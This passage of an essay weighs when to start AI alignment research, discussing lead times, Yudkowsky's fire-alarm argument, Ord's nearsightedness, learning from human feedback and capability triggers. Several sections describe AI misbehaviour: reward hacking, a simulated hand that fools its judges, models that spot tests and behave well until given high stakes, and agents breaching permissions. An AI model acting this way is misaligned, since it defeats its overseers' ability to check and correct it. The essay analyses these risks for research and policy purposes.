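The revision therefore makes an early start about 3.5 times as valuable. These figures are based on the assumption that unfinished methods give no protection. If half-finished methods gave half the protection, the early start would be worth 9.5 points instead of 8.4, so the assumption has little effect on the result.

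The lead time also affects the case for starting today less than one might expect. If the methods took 16 years to develop instead of eight, the chance that work begun today would finish too late would rise from 20% to 36%, but the benefit of starting today rather than in four years would fall slightly, to 6.8 percentage points.

An early start is worth its cost if

r × u × H > C,

where r is the reduction in the chance of being late, u is the chance that the early work turns out to be useful, H is the harm it would then prevent and C is the extra cost of starting early. Take a disaster that would cause $100 billion in damage, and suppose early work has a 10% chance of being useful. Starting today would then be worth up to $240 million before the revision and $840 million after it. If the chance of being useful were only 1%, the larger figure would fall to $84 million.

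People's estimates of usefulness and harm can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, while the surprise changed the result by a factor of 3.5. Two people can therefore agree about how surprising AI has been and still disagree about whether to start alignment work now.

### Waiting for an agreed signal

Someone who accepts this calculation might still prefer to wait for a clear sign that dangerous systems are close, but Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such sign would come. He opened with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

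Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that no AI result would serve as such an alarm before artificial general intelligence existed, because experts could always dispute what the result meant.

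He also argued that people close to a breakthrough often can't tell that it is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People judge how far away an achievement is by how hard it feels with the tools they have, and it can feel just as hard two years beforehand as fifty. One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the last one.

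The Wright and Fermi predictions are famous because they were so wrong, and Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake by expecting AI too soon. These cases show that experts can misjudge dates badly, but not that AI will arrive earlier than expected. Yudkowsky accepts this, noting that people also said flight was decades away when it really was decades away.

Yudkowsky's prediction about disputed signs has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent general intelligence, but that most people didn't treat as signs when AI reached them. It also describes how a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI won the gold in 2025 without any such agreement. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis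 came in November 2026, some people concluded that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Yudkowsky had described people drawing the same kind of lesson from the 1997 computer chess victory.

But people can act without an alarm. The share of AI researchers who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, although there was no agreed signal in between. A company or government can also choose its own threshold in advance, without waiting for everyone to accept it. The fire-alarm argument is strongest against people who say they will start later but have not decided what would prompt them to.

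It also leaves open whether anything useful can be done now. Yudkowsky advised researchers who think nothing can to spend two hours seriously looking for an approach before giving up. He borrowed Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. That is a good reason for researchers to look for useful work, but they may not find any.

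### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a harder version of this problem because their decisions bind other people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) linked this evidence dilemma, between acting too early and waiting too long, to capability surprises. If AI capabilities advance suddenly while governments wait, it may be too late to reduce the risk.

The strength of the evidence also varies by risk. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of cybersecurity risks and of harm from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. One such danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control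 but were improving in relevant areas.

Companies faced the same dilemma in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl wrote in Transformer that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released models with extra protections against misuse in biology. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. That year's laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better than those without, suggests that the immediate danger from novices may have been small. But such a trial takes months to run and publish, so it can't guide a release decision that a company has to make within a week.

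In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point out that industries used calls for better evidence to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. The comparison is imperfect because scientists already had considerable evidence of harm in both cases, while nobody has yet observed an AI system permanently escaping human control. Their main recommendation, that governments begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks, fits the AI case better.

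Research is easier to justify than restriction under the evidence dilemma, because it can produce the missing evidence. An experiment on whether models mislead their overseers gives a regulator either grounds to act or a reason to hold back, depending on the result.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and they asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. When few people work on a problem, the next researcher is more likely to find something that others have missed. That supports spending more than the current amount, though it doesn't show that a third is the right share.

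### Research on the wrong kind of system

The strongest reason to wait is that researchers may not know what they are preparing for. The philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that developers have built another kind, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools now make the work easy. Ord thought that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it in 2014 instead of later.

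He thought other kinds of work were more valuable early on. An hour spent recruiting people might lead to a hundred hours of work later, and a group heading in the wrong direction loses less if it notices sooner. He made an exception for research with many stages that must be done in order, because adding people at the end can't make up for the missing years. But he was unsure how early such research has to start, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

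One of Ord's readers replied that a group attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and that if it only talks about research it will attract people who like talking about it instead. Another noted that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, work done soon counts for more in the 10-year case, because fewer other people will have contributed by then. Ord accepted that some early research would be necessary to attract people and to learn which risks were credible.

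His 2014 advice also depended on having 25 to 35 years. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and leading researchers gave it an even chance by 2050. By 2026 his own median for transformative AI was 2038, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defined this roughly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. The definitions differ, but his date is only two years earlier than the median expert's. The case for direct research is stronger largely because twelve of those years have passed, which would have happened without any capability surprises.

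Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, so he recommends preparing for both early and late arrival. He gives a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results loses only about a fifth of its expected value because it might come too late. Direct work today may also be worth more than the same work later because few people work on AI safety now, and he thinks this advantage sometimes outweighs the loss from waiting for a longer project's results. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be focusing too much on that possibility.

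### What became of early alignment work

Alignment work from before large language models gives some idea of how serious nearsightedness is. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) as an example of work that people could already do. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, who later commissioned the MATH forecasts. They described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot:

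- It knocks over a vase because going around would take longer.
- It covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one, and collects its reward.
- It does careless work because its owner has no time to check every room.
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- It learns to clean offices and then behaves dangerously in a factory.

A critic in 2020 could have called this misdirected, because the robot learned from rewards while GPT-3 learned to predict text. Then reasoning models brought reinforcement learning back to the centre of AI development, and the second problem became an everyday concern. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2026 edition that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Experimenting safely, which mattered little for a chatbot that only wrote text, matters again for agents that run commands on real computers.

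The 2016 paper therefore named problems better than Ord's worry would suggest, but it did not solve them. Eight years later, the paper in *Science* still listed oversight and behaviour in new situations among the areas that needed breakthroughs. Naming a problem early helps researchers recognise it when it appears, but that is much less useful than a method that works, and the eight-year example above assumed that researchers would end up with such methods.

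#### Learning from human feedback

One early project did produce a widely used method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which addressed the problem of rewarding behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define. Nobody could easily write a formula for a good backflip, for example, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. The method works like this:

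1. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one.
2. A second model learns to give each clip a score that predicts the person's choices.
3. The robot trains to earn high scores, and the person compares some of its new attempts.

If the second model gives clip A a score of a and clip B a score of b, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

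Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a curve of the same shape, and here too a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the person's choices. The simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Researchers later replaced the clips with written answers, and OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. It took about five years to get from the backflip to a mass-market product. This is only one case, and companies had a commercial reason to finish the work, but it suggests that lead times of several years are realistic.

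The early experiments also exposed a weakness while it was still harmless. The method rewards whatever people approve of, and one simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More capable systems may be better at fooling the people who judge them, and the paper in *Science* gives false but convincing answers as an example. Researchers who had waited for ChatGPT would have had five fewer years to think about this problem.

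#### Whether it sped up capabilities

Critics argue that training language models with human feedback did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. The method turned the models into assistants people wanted to use. ChatGPT's success then drew money into AI and pushed companies to compete, which may have brought dangerous systems closer. Even sceptics of catastrophic risk acknowledge the commercial effect. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls this kind of alignment "instrumental" in bringing language models to market.

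Defenders reply that someone would have developed the method soon anyway, and that training a model on examples of good answers works nearly as well. They also attribute much of ChatGPT's success to its simple chat window, which let the public discover abilities that language models already had. They add that researchers can hardly study the deeper flaws of human feedback until the basic version works.

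Nobody can rerun the years after 2017 without learning from human feedback, so how much the method sped up AI is guesswork. By the lead-time argument, alignment research that brings dangerous systems forward by a year is worthwhile only if it saves more than a year of later alignment work. Learning from human feedback may pass this test, since much later research builds on it. But the concern that alignment research can speed up AI is serious enough that being "alignment research" isn't a sufficient reason to fund a project. Research with little commercial use, such as work on detecting deception, is less likely to speed up AI.

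Researchers can also read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord described this as an extraordinary and unexpected benefit for safety. An alignment researcher in 2014 could not have designed a method around it. This supports Ord's earlier point that later researchers have better tools. He now worries that developers might give up readable reasoning for more capable models.

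### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into work other than early alignment research. AI often does better on tests than in use, so a surprising benchmark score is weak evidence of how much harm a system will do. They also regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean the true risk might be zero.

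Narayanan and Kapoor think research could show whether the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment are true of real systems. They compare this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The number reflected imprecise measurements, and further observations settled the question.

They doubt those assumptions because organisations normally test a technology in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. If a robot is asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will shut it down long before letting it run a factory. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Stronger computer security, for example, helps against both criminals and misaligned AI systems.

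An AI that steals to get paperclips is easy to catch if it does so in a low-stakes role. But a system that can tell when people are testing it may behave well until it has a high-stakes role, and the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI will also help to detect it. That may be true, but the engineering needed to solve this problem is alignment research, which someone still has to do.

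Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose alignment work before risks are visible. Their list of "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops, includes more funding for research on AI risks. The asteroid example also supports early research, since astronomers settled the question by observing a danger that probably wouldn't materialize. The disagreement is about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor would like more research on how criminals actually use AI, for instance, and they think safety researchers focus too heavily on what models can do.

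They object much more strongly to restrictions. Downes, who disagrees with their position, quotes their complaint that extraordinary interventions "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". This is a reasonable objection to banning a model, but not to funding research, which restricts nobody. Resilience also takes time to build, and they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. If dangerous systems could arrive early, that is a reason to start both alignment research and resilience work sooner.

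### Would this justify haste over any threat?

An argument based on small probabilities and enormous harms can seem to justify too much. One reader of the fire-alarm essay remarked that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion. If a possible catastrophe is reason enough to start work, then preparing for aliens seems justified too.

How much a surprise should matter depends partly on how likely people already thought the risk was. Someone who thought dangerous AI had a 5% chance of arriving within eight years might raise that to 20%. The same fourfold increase would take someone who started at one in a million to four in a million, which they could reasonably go on ignoring. Companies are spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable, which is a reason to start well above one in a million, while there is no comparable evidence that aliens are on their way.

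Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the starting estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Neither approach works for AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for using the formula above to set a budget. But a funder who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing is sensible only if the risk is tiny or the research is useless.

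Ord makes a similar point about dates. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't just because experts think it might not. But the mayor also shouldn't empty the town for years. The same reasoning applies to pandemics and asteroids, which people study before they can see a particular one coming. This reasoning justifies preparing in proportion to the risk, starting with the cheapest and most reversible steps.

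A capability surprise doesn't justify raising every estimate. When Ajeya Cotra found in August 2026 that milestones were arriving faster than she had predicted, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she didn't think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes.

### Triggers and slower development

Companies and governments could decide now what they will do when tests reveal certain abilities, without predicting when dangerous systems will arrive. Bengio and colleagues recommended this in *Science*, proposing that strict rules take effect automatically when AI reaches a capability milestone and that requirements relax if progress slows. People who expect dangerous systems in 2028 and people who expect them in 2060 could support the same rule. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable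 models, often with measures tied to capabilities.

A trigger works only if someone notices that a model has crossed the threshold. The paper in *Science* warns that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A slightly different setting or some extra training may bring out an ability that the tests missed. It therefore recommends large safety margins, with rules that take effect well before the danger point. Between one test and the next, a sudden gain like GPT-3's in three-digit addition could still carry a model past the whole margin.

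A company that promises to adopt a safety measure when its models reach a certain capability, called a trigger, must also have that measure ready by then. Companies already know how to restrict access to a dangerous model, but nobody has yet developed a method for supervising a model whose work no human can check. If that method takes eight years to develop and a model reaches the trigger in three, the company can keep its promise only by stopping development. Triggers are therefore a good way to decide when to use a safety measure, but they don't remove the need for early research.

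Slowing down AI development would give researchers more time. In the example with a 20% chance of dangerous systems within eight years, delaying their arrival by one year would cut the chance of being late to 17.7%, the same as starting the research a year earlier. The delay might be more valuable than an earlier start, because researchers could use the extra year to study more advanced systems and could better judge what work is needed. Cotra, who called the world "profoundly unprepared", welcomed the growing support for making such a slowdown possible.

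A slowdown delays the benefits of AI, and it requires competitors to agree or a government to compel them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that policies that limit who can build powerful AI may concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build the ability to oversee transformative AI now, while it is still unclear what they will need to do. This would keep a slowdown possible without committing anyone to it. Alignment research can begin before any of these policies are in place, and a slowdown would achieve little if nobody used the time for research.

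### After the incidents of 2026

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts security incidents that AI agents caused in 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. These incidents are now enough to justify work on keeping agents within their permissions, without an argument from surprising exam scores.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* would class such incidents as warning shots. A warning shot is an event such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory, while a fire alarm is a milestone that people agree means general intelligence is near. The incidents show that agents can do damage, but not when much more capable systems will arrive. They also don't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, since people could still investigate and restrain the agents.

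The incidents raise the chance that some early research will be useful, which is u in the formula above. An increase in u can matter more than another surprising result. In 2014 Ord could reasonably fear that alignment researchers would prepare for systems that nobody built. Researchers in 2026 can study what real agents did, test whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped them, and discard ideas that fail.

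Known incidents are less helpful for dangers that remain hidden. People can learn only from incidents that someone detects and reports, and LawAI is concerned that gaps in reporting rules will leave some undisclosed. A system that successfully hides its misbehaviour will not appear in the record, so a safeguard that would have stopped every known incident might still fail against it. The lead-time argument now applies mainly to such systems and to those whose work is too advanced for anyone to check.
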